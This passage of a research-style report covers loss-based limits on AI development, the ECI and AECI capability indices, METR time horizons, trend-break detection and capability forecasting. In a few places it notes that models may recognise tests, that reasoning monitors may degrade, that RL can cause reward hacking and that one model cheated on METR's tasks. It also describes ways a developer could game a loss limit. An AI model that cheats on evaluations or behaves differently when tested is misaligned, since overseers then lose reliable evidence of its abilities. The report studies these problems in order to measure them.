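Pachocki wants developers to use loss to control the pace of development as well as to observe it. Developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. They would then agree on further limits in the same way. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects the current monitors to get less reliable as loss falls, and models to recognise more often that someone is testing them. By the time such models are first used, there should also be shared rules for evaluating them and for trying to find flaws in the developer's argument that they are safe.

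A limit gives developers a reason to distort the measure. As an extreme example, Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text with a Z in it, but could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. A less obvious trick would be to multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 0.1 to a meaningless token. This raises the loss on every real token by

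−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105,

so a model with a true loss of 0.69 would report 0.795. The developer could undo the change in one line of code.

An inspector with access to the model's probabilities would easily find either trick. It is harder to object to a developer who changes the order of training. The summary in oaoage lists this problem among Kaplan's drawbacks, since choices about training and test format can shift the figure. For example, a developer could keep most code out of pretraining and add it after measuring the base model's loss. Developers already have good reasons to train in several stages, so an outsider could not tell from the order alone whether the developer meant to avoid the limit. The rule would have to specify which checkpoint counts.

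Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known dataset. But in a comment on the same post, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman expects that a developer could raise loss with only a trivial effect on the abilities that matter.

Even an honestly measured limit would leave developers free to improve their models by other means. Ivanov estimated how much this matters by fitting

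ECI = a − b · loss + c · date

to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. The coefficient c came to 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is the progress one would expect with no change in loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov concludes that, if the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

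The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the companies behind these models were free to work on pretraining as well, and under a cap they would move researchers and chips to post-training. Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to scale up RL, which "may be a more dangerous path" (the post, quoted in The Rupture Brief). This is plausible, since RL can lead to reward hacking, but testing it directly would require comparing equally capable models, some with more pretraining and some with more RL.

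Stein-Perlman argues that developers would keep finding better algorithms under a cap, and that rapid progress could follow as soon as the cap ended or a rival stole the work. If gw is right, OpenAI has already gone through something similar by accident, so a flat loss curve would be poor evidence that a pause was working. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on compute, or a mandatory delay before developers deploy new models.

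### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan proposes tracking several quantities together, which according to oaoage are a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and continue to support outside evaluators, including some embedded in the company. An earlier Anthropic post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed three related measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute between uses.

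These measures would cover the main things that loss does not capture. An index of overall capability rises when RL makes a model better at its tasks. A measure of how much AI speeds up research could reveal progress that has not yet reached any model. Tests of whether a model can evade its monitors are directly relevant to Pachocki's milestone, because a developer has to know whether its monitors still work before it can say they are good enough.

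But none of these quantities is defined as exactly as loss. A capability index depends on which benchmarks go into it. A model that fails to evade a monitor in a test may lack the ability or may have recognised the test. Researchers can also disagree about how much of a project AI did if a person chose the question and AI ran the experiments.

The two proposals overlap. Pachocki proposed from the start that limits use "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures for pacing. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's analysts of the OpenAI data, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a limit should depend chiefly on loss. The scores of o1 and o3 are strong evidence that it should not, since a cap just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed both.

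Loss is more useful for deciding when to run other tests. A developer could rerun its full set of ability tests each time loss falls by another 0.02, which would mean a new round about every seven weeks at the rate since February 2026. The developer would not have to guess in advance which ability will appear. But under this rule, OpenAI would have run no new rounds between GPT-4, at 0.91, and o1, at 0.904, although o1 scores 16 points higher on Epoch's index. The schedule therefore needs a second trigger for progress after pretraining, such as the amount of compute the developer has used for RL.

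## Capability indices, time horizons and breaks in trend

A capability index can supply that second trigger, provided that researchers can put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. That left little room for higher scores on GSM8K, while progress had barely begun to register on OTIS Mock AIME. But if enough models take both tests, their scores show how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is.

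Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined benchmarks in this way. Their method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who answered different exam questions. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

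The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When the questions are all about equally hard, the steepness is high, and a small gain in ability takes a model from near zero to near 100%.

As an invented example, take two benchmarks with a steepness of 0.2, one with difficulty 140 and the other with difficulty 155.

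| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

These curves are close to those of two real tests, OTIS Mock AIME and the much harder FrontierMath. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 has an ability of 150 and scored 87% and 25% on the same tests.

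To estimate a new model's ability, one runs the formula backwards:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α,

where s is the score. Suppose the model gets 60% on the easier benchmark and 10% on the harder one. The first score implies an ability of 142.0 and the second 144.0. No single ability fits both, so the program chooses the one with the smallest total squared error, about 142.2. This is closer to the first figure because, at this level, a gain in ability raises the score on the easier benchmark more than three times as fast.

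In practice the difficulties are unknown too, so the program estimates all the unknowns at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The formula contains no dates or training compute, so it does not assume the steady rise they found over time.

The benchmark scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore fixes two points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI notes that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested that model. Anyone tracking the index should recompute the whole series each time instead of adding the newest ECI value to an old chart.

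Older models also have less certain scores. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 between 115 and 133, and GPT-5.1 between 149 and 152. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version of the statistical model behind the scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Anthropic's version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines its internal results with Epoch's public data, but few scores link the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. AECI is useful for monitoring because Anthropic can place a model on the scale before releasing it.

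### From task lengths to a time horizon

An ECI score such as 150 has no everyday meaning, whereas the time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, who proposed the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time.

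The calculation again uses a logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ H − log₂ t)),

where t is how long the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Four hours is two doublings from each, so the horizon is four hours. On the same curve, the model reaches 90% success only on tasks of about 27 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for four-hour tasks. Nor does it mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes.

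Capability indices and time horizons mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that ability scores alone explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons across the models with both measures. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if models improved steadily, their time horizons would appear to jump as they passed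 through the flat stretch, as a measurement artefact of the choice of tasks.

The human completion times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out slower people who gave up. ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are all wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

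The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. A bias that grows with task length would distort the measured growth. For example, METR may have had stronger experts working on the harder tasks. Their times would then be too short for the long tasks in particular, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

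### METR's November 2026 update

On METR's original tasks, the best models' time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or three- to fourfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three working days for a skilled person.

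Tenfold annual growth in time horizons was already visible early in the year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers could no longer increase RL spending so quickly. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

At this rate, METR will soon run out of long tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already increased the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In spring, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what the larger collection could measure too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. A model with an even chance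 on each of the five would solve at least four of them 19% of the time, so five tasks are too few to tell whether a high score reflects ability or luck.

New tasks also soon become too short to measure the best models. If the longest tasks are four times as long as the best model's horizon, the horizon catches up with them in about seven months. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, not counting the time to design the tasks.

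Longer tasks do not solve every problem. METR could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. When a model cheats, the tester has to count the run as a success, a failure or no attempt, and the time horizon depends on that choice. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Testers can no longer use human performance as the target on such tasks and have to compare the quality of the results instead.

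Much research has no answer that a program can check, so METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes both tasks and notes that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may not carry over to them.

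### How soon a trend break becomes visible

Ability and the logarithm of the time horizon both rise in nearly straight lines when plotted against release date. A trend break is a change in the slope of such a line. Noise in the scores can look like a break, so a monitor has to compare the apparent change with the uncertainty in the slope.

Take an invented company that releases a model every two months. Its index rises by 15 points a year and then, after a known date, by 30. Each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the new slope, which is the typical error in estimating it, is

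SE = 2 / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is each new model's release date in years and t̄ is their average. With four models at 0, 2, 4 and 6 months, the sum is 0.139 and the standard error is 5.4 points a year. If the old slope is known exactly, the real difference of 15 is 2.8 times as large.

| New models | Period they span | Standard error (points a year) | Difference of 15, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
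| 3 | 4 months | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 8 months | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 10 months | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Suppose the company raises an alarm when the new slope is two standard errors above the old one. Noise alone would trigger the alarm about 2% of the time. With four models, the alarm would detect a real doubling of the slope almost 80% of the time.

Usually the company doesn't know the date of a break in advance and has to estimate it from the same data. Each date it tries is another chance to mistake a short run of lucky scores for a break. If it tries ten dates at the same alarm level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 20%. To bring that back to around 2%, it would have to require about 2.8 standard errors at each date. With four models, it would then detect a real doubling only half the time, and it would need five, spanning eight months, to detect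 it almost 90% of the time. Uncertainty in the old slope delays detection further.

In Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on the date chosen for the break in trend. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the company tried several dates. With the break at the release of Opus 4.5, AECI growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, about two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. So little data follows the second date that a single strong model determines the slope. A one-off jump followed by the old rate of progress would fit the data equally well.

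Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a detector that estimates the break date. With moderate noise, it found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. This is faster than in the invented example because the detector raised an alarm whenever the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold, however uncertain that ratio was. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of the simulations without any acceleration, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. At the average rate, if one period in five contains a real doubling and the detector catches every one, about 60% of its alarms are false. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag periods for further investigation.

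On real data, the detector placed a break in April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the original scale. This is a 1.95-fold increase, from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI also found that growth in the best time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. It attributes both changes to reasoning models and the growing use of RL. However, OpenAI released o1-preview, the earliest reasoning model in Epoch's data, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. The method may have caused this gap. If scores jump suddenly but the detector can fit only two connected lines, the second line often has to start rising before the jump to come close to the later scores.

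Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of several capability series and measured how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not establish the exact rate of improvement.

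The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That could mean the speed-up was limited to the kinds of work developers trained for. But the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

### Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a more recent break, using internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty, because the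 95% interval does not account for the choice of method. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the data from public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation much harder to defend. An outside group that sees only released models would therefore have weaker evidence that the rate has changed.

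A second indicator supports the same conclusion. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private risk report, while the public version put the research speed-up below a factor of 2. Both estimates depend on Anthropic's internal data, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the old slope too shallow and the acceleration too large. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined trend less reliable than Anthropic's.

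METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's help would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

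The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the change to Anthropic getting the speed-up from RL later than the industry as a whole. On this account, the industry's trend broke in 2024, as Epoch found, and Anthropic's broke in 2025. The lower ratio for all developers together fits this explanation well, because a company that catches up changes its own trend more than the industry's. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Updates from METR report* that AI is speeding up research, but also thinks that part of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through RL.

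A rough check using Epoch's public scores suggests that catching up with the leader would explain less than a third of the change in Anthropic's growth rate. In October 2025, the best Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, had an ECI of 146.4, and GPT-5 Pro had 150.3. Closing that gap over the next year would have added about 4 points to Anthropic's growth, but going from 15.5 points a year to 1.9 times that rate means gaining about 14 extra points. Anthropic's earlier rate also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's reading, because it was already close to the 16 or so points a year that the whole frontier reached after April 2024. This suggests that Anthropic had shared in the first speed-up. However, the comparison mixes AECI with ECI, and the scores of single models are uncertain by about 3 points.

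Time horizons give less support to a second acceleration. If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth of about 17 points a year, close to the ECI's growth rate since 2024. At Anthropic's new rate, horizons would double every two months. But METR's figure covers public models from all developers, so it could miss a change that is largest in one company's unreleased models.

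This evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks sped up after October 2025 by more than catching up can explain. How much AI contributed is much less certain. If Anthropic was only late to benefit from RL, its growth should settle near that of its rivals. If AI now does much of the research, growth should keep rising as the models improve, and other developers that use AI in the same way should see breaks in their own trends. The answer also matters for safety commitments, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

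### What an index hides

A benchmark measures ability well only near its difficulty. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5. On a test of 100 questions, chance can easily produce either rise. Once the best models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores are weak evidence of which is better. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, points out that spreading the questions over a wide range of difficulty only partly helps, because it leaves fewer questions at each level.

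Mistakes in a benchmark's official answers can limit how high a model scores. If 5% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. The formula would put the model's ability about 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable the model is, and progress would seem to stop there.

Developers of an index can add harder benchmarks, but few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so there is little evidence about its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The index is therefore least certain for the most capable models, which a monitor most wants to measure.

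Training aimed at benchmarks can raise an index without a matching gain in other work. If a developer starts tuning its models to benchmarks more heavily, the index may show a trend break that has little to do with general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this, which would make their models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. Testing models on questions that no developer has seen is a good check. If the gain is much smaller on those questions than on the published benchmarks, tuning probably caused part of the benchmark gain.

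The most serious limitation for safety is that a single index can stay on trend while one skill improves sharply. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 40 benchmarks, one of which tests hacking. If a model's hacking score alone rises by 20 points, the index rises by half a point, which would go unnoticed with noise of 2 points. The weights are also partly arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its influence, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

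Real models have uneven profiles. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, than their overall ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Several Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Highly specialised models can get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI and do not fit on one scale of difficulty.

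A monitor can look for skills that an overall capability index doesn't show by comparing a model's score on each benchmark with the score predicted from its overall ability. If the predicted score on a hacking test is 10% and the model scores 40%, it may be better at hacking than its overall ability would predict. One surprising score could also come from luck or tuning, so it is a reason to run more hacking tests.

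Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general ECI does not, so it can rise while the ECI stays on trend. For each of these indices, Epoch requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. A dangerous skill that only one benchmark measures therefore can't have its own index, so a monitor has to follow the scores on that benchmark directly.

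## Forecasting an ability before it appears

Benchmarks measure what existing models can do. To prepare for a dangerous skill, a developer has to predict the score of a model that nobody has trained yet. This is easiest when scores have already begun to rise, because the developer can extrapolate from the trend.

### From training budget to score

A developer knows how much compute it plans to spend on a training run. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula that converts this number directly into accuracy on a benchmark:

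−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. The 72% forecast for GPT-3's three-digit addition came from the same kind of formula, with the number of parameters in place of compute. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first corrected for guessing:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random).

A score of 40% on a test with four options becomes 20%, for example.

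Suppose corrected accuracy is 20% at one training budget and 40% at ten times that budget. The negative logarithm of accuracy has fallen by 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92. The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in compute reduces this value by the same percentage.

| Training compute | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

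Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on the science questions in SciQ to 5.6 points on the word problems in GSM8K.

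Other forecasters first predict an intermediate quantity, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and then convert it into accuracy. When Krajewski and colleagues compared the approaches, the average error was 4 to 5 points for this two-step method and 1.5 points for a formula that predicts accuracy directly. They think errors in the first step grow in the second.

The formula can't predict when a flat score will start to rise. The researchers fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula also applies to only one mixture of training data at a time. When the researchers trained models on web text alone, with similar amounts of compute, the models scored at chance on code and mathematics, so a forecast based only on compute would have overestimated these abilities.

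### Why multiple-choice scores resist extrapolation

Loss follows compute closely, but a mark on a multiple-choice question is several calculations away from loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how each calculation weakens the link between the mark and compute. The marking program starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. It converts this to a probability, divides by the total probability of the listed options, and gives a mark if the correct option has the largest share.

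For each question in 12 benchmarks, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in each of five families. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That fell to about 40% after they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed options. Correlations fell again after they converted these shares to scores.

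Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast mostly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, one wrong answer 0.01, and the other two 0.01 between them. The correct answer has half of the total, and the model is marked correct. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04 but the first wrong answer 0.05, and the other two still have 0.01 between them. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but its share has fallen to 40% and the model is marked wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. The Brier score has the same problem, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

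These results are compatible with the accurate forecasts from the direct formula, which missed by only 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge. Krajewski and colleagues predicted an average over the whole benchmark, where unpredictable changes on single questions partly cancel out, and they trained all their models in the same way. Researchers can therefore predict how many questions a model will get right without knowing which ones. Such a forecast is less useful if only a handful of questions test the dangerous skill.

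### Forecasts from models that already exist

Few organisations can afford to train a series of models to make a forecast, so most have to use published results from models that differ in design, data and post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can perform very differently after post-training. It therefore estimates a score near the top of the range for each level of compute. If ten models with similar compute score between 20% and 60%, a monitor should plan for the next one to reach 60%, even if the average is 40%.

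Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts the score of the best agent at a given date, where an agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. It compares six methods on 38 models. Two predict a benchmark score directly from release date or pretraining compute, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, and then the benchmark score from that. The measure is either a model's Elo rating, based on which of two models' answers users preferred, or the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separated the models.

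The main forecasts extended the straight-line trend in Elo ratings over time and converted each rating into a benchmark score. There were separate forecasts for simple agents and for agents with carefully optimised tools and prompts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 survey participants.

| Benchmark | Apollo Research, simple agent, January 2026 | Apollo Research, optimised agent, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
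|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for optimised agents was 6 points too high on software bugs and 16 points too low on hacking. Human forecasters made similar errors on both. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert, progress was much faster than the forecast for simple agents. That comparison is not quite fair because the best score came from only five of the seven tasks and Apollo Research made no RE-Bench forecast for optimised agents. The median survey forecast was very close to the best score.

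Apollo Research also predicted that optimised agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The predicted date was only about a month early, but the forecast was a smooth curve, while the actual record barely moved for months and then rose 13 points at once.

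This success is also hard to interpret because the benchmark has faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a check of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores 93.9% must have passed many of these faulty tests. Some of the benchmark material had also leaked into training data, which may have helped the model pass them.

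Hacking ability improved faster than expected. Apollo Research estimated that models would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with an interval starting in April. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had already solved every challenge it attempted by February, and Mythos Preview did the same in April. Anthropic left out 5 of the 40 challenges for technical reasons, so a score on the full set could be as low as 87.5%, but progress was still much faster than the central forecast. Apollo Research had warned that its estimates might be too low because most of its data came from models that had improved through pretraining rather than RL.

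People also found it harder to forecast dangers that had no numerical trend. The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

### Fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

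If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created one by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. Weak models then began to score above chance on tasks that only stronger models could do with ordinary prompting. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models could do these tasks.

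The researchers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on different numbers of examples. They described the scores with

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the starting score, A is how fast the score rises, and E is the loss at which it begins to rise. They then fitted a second formula for how E changes with the number of examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c,

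where k, a and c are constants. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.2 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls by a factor of four, the required loss falls by 0.1. Extending this pattern to a prompt with five examples gives a loss of about 1.72. A developer can then use the scaling law for loss to estimate how large a model would have to be to reach that loss.

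Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the correct loss. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
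|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This lead time is useful but short. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average coding performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those smaller models could already solve some of the problems. An error of 0.1 in loss can also be large in practice. For the LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues equate a 0.15 fall in loss with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters.

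That calculation comes from the researchers' attempt to forecast results on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that models would start to improve at 325 billion parameters, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data. The data must match because a second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed only in its data, reached the MMLU threshold earlier, even when the researchers measured both versions' loss on the same text.

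The method requires solved examples of the task, often at least a few hundred. For a dangerous skill, the developer would have to collect those examples and create a model that is better at the skill. The fine-tuned model is also evidence of present risk, because if a few hundred examples are enough to bring out the skill, anyone who can fine-tune the current model may be able to do the same.

It is less clear whether forecasting by fine-tuning works for agents. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be less effective when a task combines many skills. They also do not know whether it speeds up the development of an ability or reveals one that the model already has. Berti and colleagues describe an alternative to fine-tuning, which is to find simpler tasks on which small models' results correlate with the later ability.

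### Counting very rare successes

A score of zero may only mean that the tester made too few attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept sampling answers to each question until the model had produced a fixed number of correct ones. They estimated its success rate as

PU = r / K,

where r is the number of correct answers and K is the number of attempts. If the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 0.005%. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 attempts.

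With so few successes, the estimate for any one question is rough. It also tends to be too high, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. When the true rate is very low and r is 2, the estimate is about twice the true rate on average. Averaging over many questions reduces the random error but not this bias. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove the bias.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a separate curve to each question, using the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the largest model's results. For questions too hard to measure directly, they used the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

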